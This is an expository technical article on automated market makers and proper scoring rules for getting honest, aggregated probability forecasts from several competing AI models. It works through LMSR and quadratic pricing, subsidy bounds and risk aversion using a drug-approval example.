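# Designing automated market makers to elicit honest forecasts from competing AI systems

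## What a market among AI models is, and what honesty means in it

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell claims about future events. They buy a claim if they think the event is likely and sell it if they think the event is unlikely, and observers read the price as a probability. Most such markets serve human traders, but an organiser can also run one only for AI models, to get a single probability from several models that disagree.

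Suppose a hospital group is deciding how much of a new drug to order and wants a single probability that a regulator will approve it by 30 June. It asks five models from different developers. All five read the news, and four of them give a probability of 0.8 on that basis. The fifth also searches the registries where companies record their clinical trials, finds an encouraging entry, and gives 0.9. The plain average is 0.82, which barely reflects the registry entry. Picking the model with the best record helps only if that model is the one that searched the registries. The group would like the fifth model's forecast to count for more on this question, without having to know beforehand which model that is. A market can do this, because a model with evidence that the price does not yet reflect can profit by trading on it.

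### Contracts, prices and market makers

The models trade a contract that pays 1 if the regulator approves the drug by 30 June and 0 otherwise. At a price of 0.60, a model that assigns approval a probability of 0.70 has an expected gain of 0.10 on each contract it buys, and a model that assigns it 0.50 has the same expected gain on each contract it sells. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it. The tutorial slides *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets* (Wang and Yu, 2026) describe the price at which trading stops as approximately the probability of the event given all the traders' information.

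That reading assumes that traders value a unit of money equally in every outcome. A trader might believe that the drug has a 0.5 probability of approval but value money twice as much if it fails, perhaps because the trader's owner has invested in the company. Wang and Yu correct for this by multiplying each probability by the value of an extra unit of money in that outcome, then rescaling the results to sum to one. This trader will act as though approval had a probability of one third, so a price that follows its trades will mislead anyone who interprets it as a belief.

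Most exchanges match traders through an order book, a running list of offers to buy and sell. A trade happens when a buyer's offer meets a seller's. An exchange with thousands of traders nearly always has someone to take the other side, but one with five models may not. If the fifth model wants to buy at 0.8 and finds no seller, the price never reflects its registry entry. The other four also have a reason to hold back. Without outside money, whatever one model wins another loses, and a model that leaves an offer open will tend to trade with models that know more than it does. An exchange can ease the shortage by collecting orders for a while and clearing them all at one price, but each buyer still needs a seller.

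An automated market maker removes that need. It is a program that always quotes a price and buys or sells at it, so the fifth model can trade as soon as it finds the entry. The program tends to lose money to traders with better information than its price reflects, and the organiser covers the loss, in effect paying for that information.

### Paying one forecaster for an honest answer

It is easiest to see how the organiser should pay for information when there is only one model. Paying the model the probability it gave to the actual outcome would reward exaggeration. Suppose the model reports a probability p that the regulator will approve the drug, and receives p if the drug is approved and 1 − p if not. A model that believes the probability is 0.8 expects 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 from an honest report, but 0.80 from a report of 1.

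Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster's expected payment is highest when it reports its true belief. The rule is strictly proper if every other forecast has a lower expected payment. Most work in this field uses one of two such rules.

- The logarithmic rule pays the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to whatever happened. With a belief of 0.8, an honest report earns 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.500 on average, and a report of 0.9 earns 0.8 ln 0.9 + 0.2 ln 0.1 = −0.545.
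- The Brier or quadratic rule charges a penalty of (p − x)², where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. With a belief of 0.8, an honest report costs 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16 on average, and a report of 0.9 costs 0.17.

The minus signs don't matter, because the organiser can add a fixed sum to every payment without changing which report is best. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), which describes a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, gives a one-line proof that honest reports minimise the expected Brier penalty. If the model believes q and reports p, its expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero when p = q. The Brier and logarithmic rules differ most at the extremes. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, but the logarithmic penalty is infinite when a model gives probability 0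 to something that then happens.

Proper scoring rules also reward research. A model with no evidence reports 0.5 and has an expected Brier penalty of 0.25. If it can consult a source that will move its probability to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal chance, its expected penalty falls to 0.16, so searching is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.09 on the same scale. Wang and Yu prove that, in general, more information never lowers the expected payment.

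In this setting, a model is honest if the probability it reports equals its belief, which is the probability its evidence and reasoning lead it to. This definition does not cover any explanation a language model may write beside the number. The mathematics assumes that the model chooses its reports to maximise its expected payment, but the payment rule does not ensure that it will.

### Paying several forecasters only for what each one adds

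The organiser could apply a proper scoring rule to each of the five models separately. Each model would maximise its expected score by reporting honestly, but the organiser would pay repeatedly for the same information. Suppose it pays every model the logarithmic score of its report minus the score of an uninformed 0.5, and the regulator approves the drug. Four of the models read the same articles and reported 0.8, so each of them receives ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.470 for the same information.

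The economist Robin Hanson proposed a remedy in the 2000s, the market scoring rule, in which the models share one forecast and take turns to change it. Each model receives the score of its own report minus the score of the report it found:

payment to model i = S(pᵢ, w) − S(pᵢ₋₁, w)

Here S is a proper scoring rule, w is the outcome, and pᵢ₋₁ is the forecast the previous model left. In the example, the forecast starts at 0.5 and the fifth model goes last.

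| Model | Report | Payment if paid separately | Payment under the shared rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.470 | 0.470 |
| Second, third and fourth | 0.8 | 0.470 each | 0 each |
| Fifth | 0.9 | 0.588 | 0.118 |
| Total | | 2.468 | 0.588 |

Those are the payments if the drug is approved. If the regulator refuses it, the first model loses 0.916 and the fifth loses 0.693 under the shared rule, so a model that moves the forecast must be able to cover a loss. If the right probability of approval is 0.9, the organiser pays about 1.69 on average with separate payments and 0.37 with the shared rule.

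Models still have an incentive to report honestly after this change. Wang and Yu explain that a model cannot influence the report it found, so it maximises the difference between the two scores by maximising its own, and under a proper rule it does that by reporting its true belief. This argument applies to a myopic model, which cares only about the present trade. A model that expects to trade again has to consider how its report will change the forecast it finds next time, and it may do better by withholding some of its information.

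When the organiser adds up the payments, the scores of the intermediate reports cancel, leaving the last score minus the first. The total therefore does not grow with the number of models, and with the logarithmic rule the organiser knows its maximum in advance. The first model still collects 0.470 for news that any of the others could have supplied. An organiser who reads the papers itself and opens the forecast at 0.8 saves that money. A cost function turns this scheme into a market. It is a formula that lets the models buy and sell contracts instead of stating probabilities, while keeping the same incentives.

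Paying only for changes matters with AI forecasters because many of them add little to a price they can already see. ForecastBench, a running test of forecasting systems, shows entrants the market price on some questions. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous writer Dominus (2026), examined the 527 forecasters that the benchmark had tested by 11 August. Among those with enough settled questions, 442 scored worse than the price they were given, and none reliably beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. A separate payment for accuracy would reward a system that copied a good price. Under the shared rule, a copier earns nothing, and a model that makes the price worse loses on average.

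*Foresight Arena* applies the same logic in its Alpha Score, which is the Brier penalty of the price on Polymarket, a large public prediction market, minus the penalty of the agent's own forecast. If the price is 0.60, the agent says 0.80 and the event happens, the agent scores 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. But the agents submit sealed forecasts, and the benchmark compares all of them with the same price, so five agents that share one insight each get full credit for it. That is fair in a ranking, but an organiser who paid agents by this score would again pay five times for the same insight.

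### Honesty, aggregation and calibration

An organiser wants honesty, aggregation and calibration from the market, but can get one without the others. Honesty means that the models trade according to their own beliefs. Aggregation means that the price combines all the models' information. Calibration means that, over many questions, prices match how often events happen, so that events priced at 0.8 happen about 80 per cent of the time.

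Honest models can fail to aggregate their information. Suppose the fifth model in the drug example reads only the registry and not the news, and that the registry alone would also lead it to 0.8. Suppose too that the two pieces of evidence are independent. Starting from even odds, each piece multiplies the odds of approval by four, so together they give odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. The first model moves the price to 0.8 based on the news. If the fifth model does not treat that price as evidence, it does not trade, because the price already matches its own forecast. Both models have been honest, but half of their information is missing from the market's forecast. The price reaches 0.94 only if the fifth model infers the first model's evidence from the price, and a scoring rule cannot teach it to do that.

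Aggregating the models' information does not guarantee a calibrated price either. If all five models learned from sources that overstate how often regulators approve drugs, the price can reflect everything they know and still be consistently too high.

A calibrated price can still contain little information. Suppose regulators approve 60 per cent of drugs, and a market prices every drug at 0.6. The market is perfectly calibrated but does not help tell one drug from another. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov separate calibration from informativeness with a standard decomposition, in which the average Brier penalty equals the uncertainty of the questions, plus the calibration error, minus the resolution. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that do not. The market that always quotes 0.6 has an average penalty of 0.24. A market that prices half the drugs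 at 0.9 and half at 0.3, with approval rates that match those prices, has an average penalty of 0.15.

These qualities can be measured only over many questions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that it takes about 350 settled yes/no forecasts to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an agent whose Brier penalty is truly 0.02 lower than the market's. An organiser asking about a single drug cannot check calibration from that drug, and has to rely on the market's design and the models' records elsewhere.

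### How well AI models forecast now

Those records have improved quickly. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within chance (p = 0.935), down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Ranked individually, four of the ten professionals still finished above every AI system. In September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

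Results from ForecastBench support the same conclusion. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports scores on the benchmark's accuracy index, where always answering 50 per cent scores 50 and perfect forecasting scores 100. Superforecasters (people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments) score 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and language models without special tuning a little over 61. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones, so their near-equal scores depend on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. There is less evidence on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists these among the remaining challenges.

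In Wilson's figures, a team of all 274 AI systems trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, far more than the team of the best ten did. Adding forecasters can make a combined forecast worse, so a market open to many models needs some way to limit the weak ones' influence on the price.

AI agents already trade on public exchanges, though under different conditions. *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a service from the investing app Public whose agents trade event contracts on Kalshi, a regulated American exchange. The agent turns a customer's request into fixed rules, which the customer approves before any trade, so its orders need not reflect a forecast of its own. Kalshi and Polymarket both run order books, where an agent can trade only if another trader takes the opposite side.

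Profits on real-money prediction markets are a poor guide to forecasting skill. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues gave six leading language models real money to trade for 57 days. All six lost money on Kalshi, between 16 and 30.8 per cent, while losses on Polymarket averaged 1.1 per cent. Forecasting ability can't easily explain such a wide gap between the two exchanges. Profit also depends on when a model trades, how much it stakes and how much risk it accepts, and any of these can make a model with accurate beliefs lose money.

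## Choosing a pricing rule that rewards an honest trade

An automated market maker needs a formula for pricing any trade. The hospital group's market has the approval contract and a second one that pays 1 if approval does not come by 30 June. Let q₁ and q₂ be the numbers of each that the market maker has sold so far, minus any it has bought back. The cost function C(q) gives the total paid into the market at those quantities, up to a constant. A model whose trade adds a bundle r to the quantities pays C(q + r) − C(q). If that number is negative, the market maker pays the model.

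The price of a contract is the slope of C, meaning the charge per contract for a very small purchase. The price rises as a model buys, so a large order costs more than its size multiplied by the opening price.

The use of a single function C follows from one modest requirement, which Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan (2013), in *Efficient Market Making via Convex Optimization, and a Connection to Online Learning*, call path independence: a trade costs the same however the trader splits it up. Order books do not have this property. If it holds, C(q) can be the charge for buying q from an empty market, and the charge for any later trade is the difference between two values of C. A model that buys ten contracts and immediately sells them back recovers exactly what it paid, and it gains nothing by splitting an order.

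### When prices can be read as probabilities

Prices can work as probabilities only if they are never negative and always sum to 1. Chen and Vaughan (2010) prove in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* that a cost function guarantees this exactly when it has three properties.

- It is differentiable, so every contract has one price at every moment. At a kink in the curve, the price for buying can exceed the price for selling. Nobody gains a free profit from that, but a model whose belief lies between the two prices has no reason to trade, and the market learns little about what it believes.
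- It is increasing, so C never falls when the market maker sells more contracts. If it did fall somewhere, a price would be negative there, and the market maker would be paying models to take a contract that can never cost them anything.
- It is translation invariant, so adding k of every contract raises C by exactly k. One of the two outcomes must happen, which means that such a set always pays k. If the prices were 0.55 and 0.40, a model could buy a small equal amount of each, pay 0.95 per pair and collect 1 whatever the regulator decided. If they were 0.60 and 0.45, it could sell pairs for 1.05 and owe only 1.

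Most designs also require C to be convex, which means that buying a contract never lowers its price. Textbooks usually assume convexity when they prove that no trade offers a sure profit. *Non-Convex Market Makers* (Cotton, 2026) treats the two properties separately. With a single contract that pays 0 or 1, no trade offers a sure profit as long as the average price of every possible trade lies between 0 and 1, and some non-convex functions meet this condition.

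Convexity matters for honesty because, as Abernethy and colleagues point out, without it a model could expect to profit from either buying or selling the same contract, so its trade would not reveal its belief. Convexity also makes it optimal for a model to buy while the price is below its belief and stop when the two are equal. On a non-convex curve, a model that follows this rule in small steps can stop before reaching a larger, more profitable trade.

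### Two standard rules

The logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) is the most common choice. With two outcomes, its cost function and the price of the approval contract are

C(q) = b ln(exp(q₁/b) + exp(q₂/b))

p₁ = exp(q₁/b) / (exp(q₁/b) + exp(q₂/b))

The larger the liquidity parameter b, the less a trade of a given size moves the price. If the market maker has sold equal numbers of both contracts, the price is 0.50, and a model must buy b ln(p/(1 − p)) approval contracts to move it to p. With more than two outcomes, each sum in the pricing formulas has one term per outcome.

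The quadratic market maker comes from the Brier rule. With two outcomes, its price is

p₁ = 1/2 + (q₁ − q₂)/(4b)

so each contract moves the price by the same amount, 1/(4b). For n outcomes, Wang and Yu give the price as pᵢ = 1/n + qᵢ/(2b) − (sum of all q)/(2nb). That formula holds only while every price lies between 0 and 1. A program that kept using it beyond that range would quote a negative price for one of the contracts and give away money, so it has to hold prices at the limit instead.

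### How a cost function and a scoring rule match

Chen and Vaughan show that every valid convex cost function has the form

C(q) = sup over p of (p·q − α(p))

Here p ranges over all probability distributions, "sup" means the largest value the expression can approach, and p·q is the expected payout on the contracts sold if p is right. The function α is a convex penalty. The market price is the p that gives the maximum. Without the penalty, the price would jump to 1 for whichever contract had sold most, and α holds it back. For the LMSR, α(p) is b times the sum of pᵢ ln pᵢ, and for the quadratic rule it is b times the sum of pᵢ². (The learning algorithm "follow the regularised leader" has the same form, which is the basis of the link to no-regret learning.)

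The penalty α, as a function of the probability of approval, also defines a scoring rule. A forecaster that reports p̂ gets one score if the regulator approves the drug and another if it does not, so its expected score is a straight line in its true belief p. The rule sets the two scores so that this line is tangent to α at p̂. A convex curve never falls below its tangents, so the forecaster can never expect more than α(p), and it expects exactly α(p) if it reports p. The rule is therefore proper. Wang and Yu also prove the converse, that every proper scoring rule comes from a convex function in this way.

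Chen and Vaughan prove in their Theorem 3 that each cost function with a strictly convex, differentiable α corresponds to one strictly proper scoring rule, and that each such rule with differentiable scores and finite expected scores for honest reports corresponds to one cost function. As long as all prices are above zero, a trade that moves the price from one value to another earns the same profit in the cost-function market as in the matching scoring-rule market, whatever the outcome.

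For the LMSR, this takes two lines to check. Taking logarithms of the price formula gives b ln pᵢ = qᵢ − C(q). If outcome i happens, a model that moved the market from q to q′ has a profit of

(q′ᵢ − qᵢ) − (C(q′) − C(q)) = b ln p′ᵢ − b ln pᵢ

which is b times the payment under Hanson's shared logarithmic rule. The organiser can therefore let each model state a probability and have the program work out the contracts. For a language model that is probably the safer interface, since it removes a calculation that the model could get wrong.

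### Why a single trade is honest

Suppose a model believes that approval has probability μ. If it buys x approval contracts, its expected profit is

μx − (C(q₁ + x, q₂) − C(q₁, q₂))

Buying slightly more changes expected profit by μ minus the current price. Because C is convex, the price never falls as x grows, so expected profit rises until the price reaches μ and falls once the price exceeds it. The same argument applies to selling. Under the LMSR, the price passes through every value between 0 and 1, so the model can always move the price to its belief, μ, and only one trade does so.

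Take an LMSR with b = 100 and an opening price of 0.50. Model A believes that approval has a probability of 0.70. It buys 100 ln(0.7/0.3) = 84.7 contracts for 51.1, or about 0.60 each. If the regulator approves the drug, it gains 33.6, and otherwise it loses the 51.1. Its expected profit depends on where it leaves the price:

| Model A moves the price to | Expected profit |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 6.1 |
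| 0.68 | 8.1 |
| 0.70 | 8.2 |
| 0.80 | 5.4 |
| 0.90 | −7.1 |

The honest trade has the highest expected profit, but small deviations reduce that profit only slightly. Stopping at 0.68 instead of 0.70 lowers model A's expected profit by less than 0.1, so the rule gives it little reason to distinguish the two. Large misstatements reduce expected profit much more, especially if they are exaggerations.

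Two more models now trade. Model B believes 0.60 and sells, and model C believes 0.80 and buys.

| Model | Price before and after | Contracts | Cash paid | Profit if approved | Profit if refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 to 0.70 | +84.7 | 51.1 | 33.6 | −51.1 |
| B | 0.70 to 0.60 | −44.2 | −28.8 | −15.4 | 28.8 |
| C | 0.60 to 0.80 | +98.1 | 69.3 | 28.8 | −69.3 |
| Total | 0.50 to 0.80 | +138.6 | 91.6 | 47.0 | −91.6 |

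Each profit is 100 times the natural logarithm of the actual outcome's new price divided by its old price. When the profits are added, the intermediate prices cancel, as the intermediate scores did under the shared rule. If the regulator approves the drug, the total is 100 ln(0.80/0.50) = 47.0, which the organiser pays. If it refuses, the total is 100 ln(0.20/0.50) = −91.6, so the traders lose 91.6, which the organiser keeps.

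The closing price of 0.80 is model C's belief, not an average of the three models' beliefs, so it reflects models A and B's information only if model C took their trades into account.

### A checklist for the designer

The one-trade proof depends on several assumptions, any of which can fail on its own. The figures below show what would then happen to model A, which should move the price from 0.50 to 0.70.

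- The model is risk neutral, so it cares only about expected profit. If model A had a wealth of 100 and maximised the expected logarithm of its wealth, a common description of a cautious investor, it would stop at about 0.60.
- It has enough money. Model A needs 51.1 to complete its trade. With a budget of 20, it would run out at 0.59.
- It has no outside stake in the price. A model that earns a bonus when the price is high will push it above its belief. A fixed stake in the drug's approval would not change a risk-neutral model's trade, but it would change a cautious one's.
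- It cannot influence the outcome. Otherwise, it could buy contracts and then work to make them pay.
- It is myopic, with no later trades to plan for.
- Trading is free. Cotton shows that a fee proportional to the number of contracts acts as a gap between buying and selling prices. With a fee of 0.02 per contract, model A would stop at 0.68. A later model would then trade only if its belief was below 0.66 or above 0.70.
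- Models can trade fractions of a contract. Abernethy and colleagues analyse the information that a market loses when it sells only whole units. With b = 100 the loss is negligible, because one contract moves a price of 0.50 by only 0.0025. With b = 2, the first whole contract costs 0.56 and a model can sell one for 0.44, so any belief between those figures stays hidden.
- The contract pays according to the event that the organiser asked about, and the model expects it to. If the model expects an error in settlement, it will forecast the settlement.
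- The model finds the most profitable trade and makes it. If model A guessed that it needed 100 contracts, it would overshoot to 0.73.

The organiser can satisfy those assumptions because it controls the fee, the unit of trade, the budget and the interface. Risk neutrality is harder to ensure, because a language model's attitude to risk depends on its training and instructions as well as on the payment rule.

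### The two rules near 0 and 1

The LMSR and the quadratic rule both reward honesty in a single trade, but they differ in how much they pay for accuracy at different prices. A fair comparison requires the same worst-case loss. An LMSR with b = 100 and a quadratic market maker with b = 138.6 can each lose at most 69.3. The table compares two moves of one percentage point. In each case, the new price matches the model's own probability estimate.

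| Move | Rule | Contracts bought | Money at risk | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.51 | LMSR | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.020 |
| 0.50 to 0.51 | Quadratic | 5.5 | 2.8 | 0.028 |
| 0.98 to 0.99 | LMSR | 70.3 | 69.3 | 0.312 |
| 0.98 to 0.99 | Quadratic | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0.028 |

In the middle of the range, the quadratic rule pays slightly more than the LMSR for the same correction. Near certainty, the LMSR pays about eleven times as much as the quadratic rule, but the model has to risk nearly thirteen times as much money. Moving from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the stated chance of refusal, which counts as a large change under the LMSR but the same as any other one-point move under the quadratic rule.

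The quadratic rule also works badly when the price reaches 0 or 1. With b = 138.6, a model can push the price from 0.50 to 1 by buying 277 contracts for 208. An approval contract then costs 1 and pays at most 1, so no model has a reason to buy more. If a careless model does, the price stays at 1, and the next model can take refusal contracts for free until the excess is gone. The careless model bears the loss, but in the meantime the market shows approval as certain, possibly without good reason.

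An LMSR price never reaches 0 or 1. Moving it from 0.50 to 0.99 costs 391, and moving it from 0.50 to 0.999 costs 621. Abernethy and colleagues trace this to the penalty α. Its slope grows without limit as a price approaches 0 or 1, which stops the price from reaching either value. The penalty itself stays finite, which keeps the organiser's loss bounded. A designer who wants a different rule can look for a penalty with both features.

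The LMSR is the better choice for rare failures and near-certain events, where the difference between 1 and 2 per cent matters, if the models have enough money to use it. The quadratic rule works just as well for questions whose probability is likely to stay between about 0.2 and 0.8, and its price is easier to predict.

Organisers who build on cryptocurrency software may meet a third rule, the constant product market maker, which exchanges such as Uniswap use. It holds a reserve of two assets and accepts any swap that leaves the product of the two amounts unchanged. Wang and Yu show that it is also a cost-function market maker, with the proper scoring rule −k√((1 − p)/p), where p is the probability given to the actual outcome and k sets the scale. The one-trade proof therefore applies to it. As p approaches zero, its penalty grows even faster than the logarithmic rule's.

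### Questions with many outcomes

The hospital group may also want to know when approval will come. It can use a single LMSR with one contract for each quarter and one for no approval that year. The five prices always sum to 1, and buying one contract lowers the prices of the others. If the group instead opened a separate yes/no market for each quarter, nothing would keep the prices consistent, and a trade in one market would not update the prices in the others. The one-trade proof still holds for the single LMSR, except that the model now moves all five prices to match its beliefs.

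This approach becomes harder as outcomes multiply. Ten companies racing for approval can finish in 3,628,800 different orders. The organiser would rather sell contracts such as "company A finishes before company B", but an LMSR over all the orders has to keep the prices of those contracts consistent with one another. Computing these prices exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of counting problems with no known fast method. Exact pricing is also #P-hard for contracts on two events both happening when the market covers many yes/no events. Prices are easy to compute in some structured cases, including knockout tournaments.

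Approximating the prices can reward traders for exploiting noise. Yahoo's Predictalot, a play-money market on an American college basketball tournament with 2⁶³ possible results, estimated LMSR prices by random sampling. Abernethy and colleagues note that sampling generally gives two different quotes for the same contract even when nobody has traded in between, so traders can profit from the difference without giving the organiser any information about the event.

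An alternative is to choose the useful contracts first and then build a cost function for them. The formula for the cost function, C, then takes its maximum over the prices that some consistent set of beliefs could produce. For contracts of the form "company i finishes in place j", those prices form a square table in which every row and column sums to 1. With ten companies, the market maker needs only 100 prices, and a computer can find the maximum quickly.

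Contracts on pairs have no such compact description, so Abernethy and colleagues let prices range over a slightly larger set defined only by simple checks, such as requiring the prices of "A before B" and "B before A" to sum to 1. Some combinations of prices in this set offer a free profit, but the traders who pushed prices out of line pay for it, so the organiser's maximum loss does not increase. Making the set too small is far more dangerous, because if prices can never approach what the contracts pay in some outcome, models that expect that outcome can keep buying at a discount, and the organiser's loss has no limit.

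### Questions with a numerical answer

For a date or a quantity, the organiser can sell contracts on intervals, such as approval between 1 and 15 May. If the program stores running totals for groups of intervals in a tree, the number of steps needed to price any range is proportional to the logarithm of the number of intervals. With a million intervals, that is a few dozen steps. The subsidy is a bigger obstacle to using many intervals than the computation. An LMSR's maximum loss is b ln n, where n is the number of intervals, so with b = 100 it is 139 for four quarters and 590 for 365 days.

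Wang and Yu describe a design that runs linked markets at several levels of detail, such as quarters, weeks and days. The finer markets have smaller values of b, which shrink fast enough to keep the total loss bounded however many levels there are. After each trade, the program trades between levels to make their prices consistent again. In their simulations with a fixed budget, the coarse prices settled quickly and the market still collected forecasts at the finer level. A single LMSR on fine intervals took longer to settle on the coarse question.

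If the organiser needs only an average, one contract and its complement are enough. For example, the first could pay the fraction of patients who respond to the drug, and the second the fraction who do not. The LMSR works unchanged because the one-trade proof depends only on the expected payout, and an honest model moves the first contract's price to the fraction it expects to respond.

For a quantity with no natural upper limit, such as the number of patients who will need the drug, Cotton describes a quadratic market maker with C(q) = mq + q²/(2λ), where m is the opening price and λ sets the liquidity. With m = 400 and λ = 0.1, a model that expects 460 patients buys six contracts, which moves the price to 460. If the true number is y, the organiser can lose up to λ(y − m)²/2, which is 2,000 if 600 patients need the drug. The organiser must cap the payout to fix its maximum loss.

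An average doesn't show the spread around it, which matters to a hospital deciding how much spare stock to hold. Wang and Yu prove that no payment for a reported variance alone can make the honest report best in general. The organiser can instead add a second contract that pays the square of the quantity, alongside the one that pays the quantity itself. The variance is then the second contract's price minus the square of the first contract's price.

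## Setting the subsidy and the liquidity

The organiser fixes the liquidity parameter b before trading starts. This choice affects how much the organiser can lose, how much a model can earn by correcting the price and, if the models avoid risk, how far they move the price. A value of b that is good for one of these can be bad for another.

### The most the organiser can lose

Under the shared logarithmic rule, the organiser pays the score of the closing price minus the score of the opening price. If outcome i happens, its loss is

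b ln(closing price of i / opening price of i)

The closing price is always below 1, so the loss is below b ln(1/opening price of i). This limit is highest for the outcome with the lowest opening price, so the worst-case loss is b ln(1/smallest opening price). If N outcomes open at equal prices, it is b ln N. With b = 100, that is 69.3 for two outcomes and 230.3 for ten. The loss approaches this limit only if the models push the price of the true outcome close to 1.

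An organiser that already has some information can open at a price other than 0.50. Suppose the hospital group has read the news and opens at 0.80. The program then starts as if it had already sold 138.6 more approval contracts than refusal contracts. With b = 100, the group can lose up to 22.3 if the regulator approves the drug and up to 160.9 if it refuses. If 0.80 is the right probability, those limits average 50.0, compared with 69.3 for a market that opens at 0.50. An informed opening price therefore saves money on average but requires a larger reserve, in this case 160.9 instead of 69.3.

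Chen and Vaughan prove a bound that covers every cost function built from a penalty α, for a market that opens with nothing sold. If outcome i happens, the organiser's loss is qᵢ − C(q) + C(0). Because C(q) is the largest value of p·q − α(p), it is at least the value for a p that puts all its probability on outcome i, which is no less than qᵢ minus the highest value of α. C(0) is minus the lowest value of α. The loss therefore cannot exceed the highest value of α minus the lowest. (The same range helps determine the regret bound of the matching learning algorithm.)

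For the LMSR, α runs from −b ln N at equal prices to 0 at certainty, so the worst-case loss is again b ln N. For the quadratic rule, α runs from b/N to b, so the loss stays below b however many outcomes there are. The drawback is lower liquidity. With ten outcomes, equal opening prices and a worst-case loss of 230.3 under both rules, the first contract sold moves the price almost twice as far under the quadratic rule as under the LMSR.

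### Choosing b from the cost of research

A model that has to pay for searches and computing needs to expect a profit that covers them. Abernethy, Kutty and colleagues (2014), in *Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets*, show that a risk-neutral trader who moves an LMSR price from p to its belief r expects to earn b × KL(r‖p). The second factor is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a yes/no question it is

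KL(r‖p) = r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p))

Multiplied by b, each term is the model's profit in one outcome, weighted by the probability it gives that outcome.

Suppose the price is 0.60 and research costing 2 would change a model's estimate to 0.65. The divergence is 0.00529, so b must be at least 2/0.00529, or 378. If the market opened at 0.50, the worst-case loss is 262. The table gives the same calculation for other estimates.

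| Belief after research | Smallest b that covers a cost of 2 | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 9,573 | 6,635 |
| 0.65 | 378 | 262 |
| 0.70 | 93 | 64 |
| 0.80 | 22 | 15 |

Small corrections are expensive to attract. When the correction is small, the divergence is close to (r − p)²/(2p(1 − p)), so halving the correction roughly quadruples the b needed to attract it. The hospital group should work out how large a forecast error would change its order, and avoid paying for corrections much smaller than that.

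The organiser needs to hold enough in reserve to cover the worst-case loss, but should usually expect to spend much less. For example, if a market with b = 378 opens at 0.50 and closes at 0.65, and 0.65 is the right probability, the organiser pays 17.3 on average.

In practice, a model has to pay for research before the result is known. If the research is equally likely to lead it to 0.65 or 0.55, the required b is 384, almost unchanged. But if three searches in four find nothing, the expected profit is only a quarter as large, and b must be about 1,530. The model must also expect to trade before any other model with the same evidence, because the shared rule pays for that evidence only once.

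### What too much liquidity does when models avoid risk

With b = 378, moving the price from 0.60 to 0.65 costs 50.5, and the model loses all of it if the regulator refuses the drug. A risk-neutral model accepts that risk for an expected profit of 2, but a risk-averse one may not.

Exponential utility is a common way to describe caution. It assigns wealth W a value of −exp(−W/T), where T is the model's risk tolerance, measured in money. A model with T = 50 would pay about 1 to avoid a coin toss that wins or loses 10.

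No value of b makes the research worthwhile for this model. Even if the price stayed at 0.60 no matter how much the model bought, its best trade would be worth no more to it than a guaranteed payment of T × KL(p‖r), which is 0.27. Its tolerance T would have to exceed 371 for any subsidy to cover the research cost of 2.

Too much liquidity also holds the price close to where it opened. To see how strongly, suppose that the models never change their beliefs and keep returning until none of them wants to trade. Let xᵢ be the number of approval contracts that model i holds, minus its refusal contracts. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). As a cautious model buys more approval contracts, extra money in the event of approval becomes less valuable to it, so it stops buying before the price reaches its belief. With exponential utility, it stops when

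log-odds of price = log-odds of belief − xᵢ/Tᵢ

It therefore holds Tᵢ × (log-odds of belief − log-odds of price). The LMSR price formula also fixes the total that the market maker has sold, at b × (log-odds of price − log-odds of opening price). That total equals the sum of the models' holdings, which gives

log-odds of price = (b × log-odds of opening price + sum of Tᵢ × log-odds of belief i) / (b + sum of Tᵢ)

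The market maker has exactly the same effect on the price as an extra trader who believes the opening price and has a risk tolerance of b. *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) proves this for any number of outcomes and any order of trading, as long as every trader keeps returning.

In one example, three models with beliefs of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.80, each with a tolerance of 50, trade in a market that opens at 0.50. With b = 10, the opening price has 6 per cent of the weight and trading stops at 0.70. With b = 100, it has 40 per cent of the weight and trading stops at 0.63. With b = 378, the value that would pay a risk-neutral model for its research, trading stops at 0.56, which is below all three beliefs.

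The other weights depend on boldness, which may be unrelated to accuracy. If the model with a belief of 0.80 had a tolerance of 500, the price with b = 10 would be 0.78. Yu and colleagues point out that if the models are risk neutral and keep their beliefs fixed, each one moves the price all the way to its own belief. The price would then jump between 0.70, 0.60 and 0.80 for as long as trading lasted.

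Under other attitudes to risk, traders' wealth also affects the final price. Yu and colleagues simulate two traders who disagree and who take larger risks when they are richer. Swapping the traders' starting wealth from 12 and 8 to 8 and 12 raises the final price of one outcome from 0.36 to 0.44. Changing who trades first moves a price by up to 0.04. They prove that the effect of trading order disappears as the number of traders grows, but a market with five models is too small to benefit much from this.

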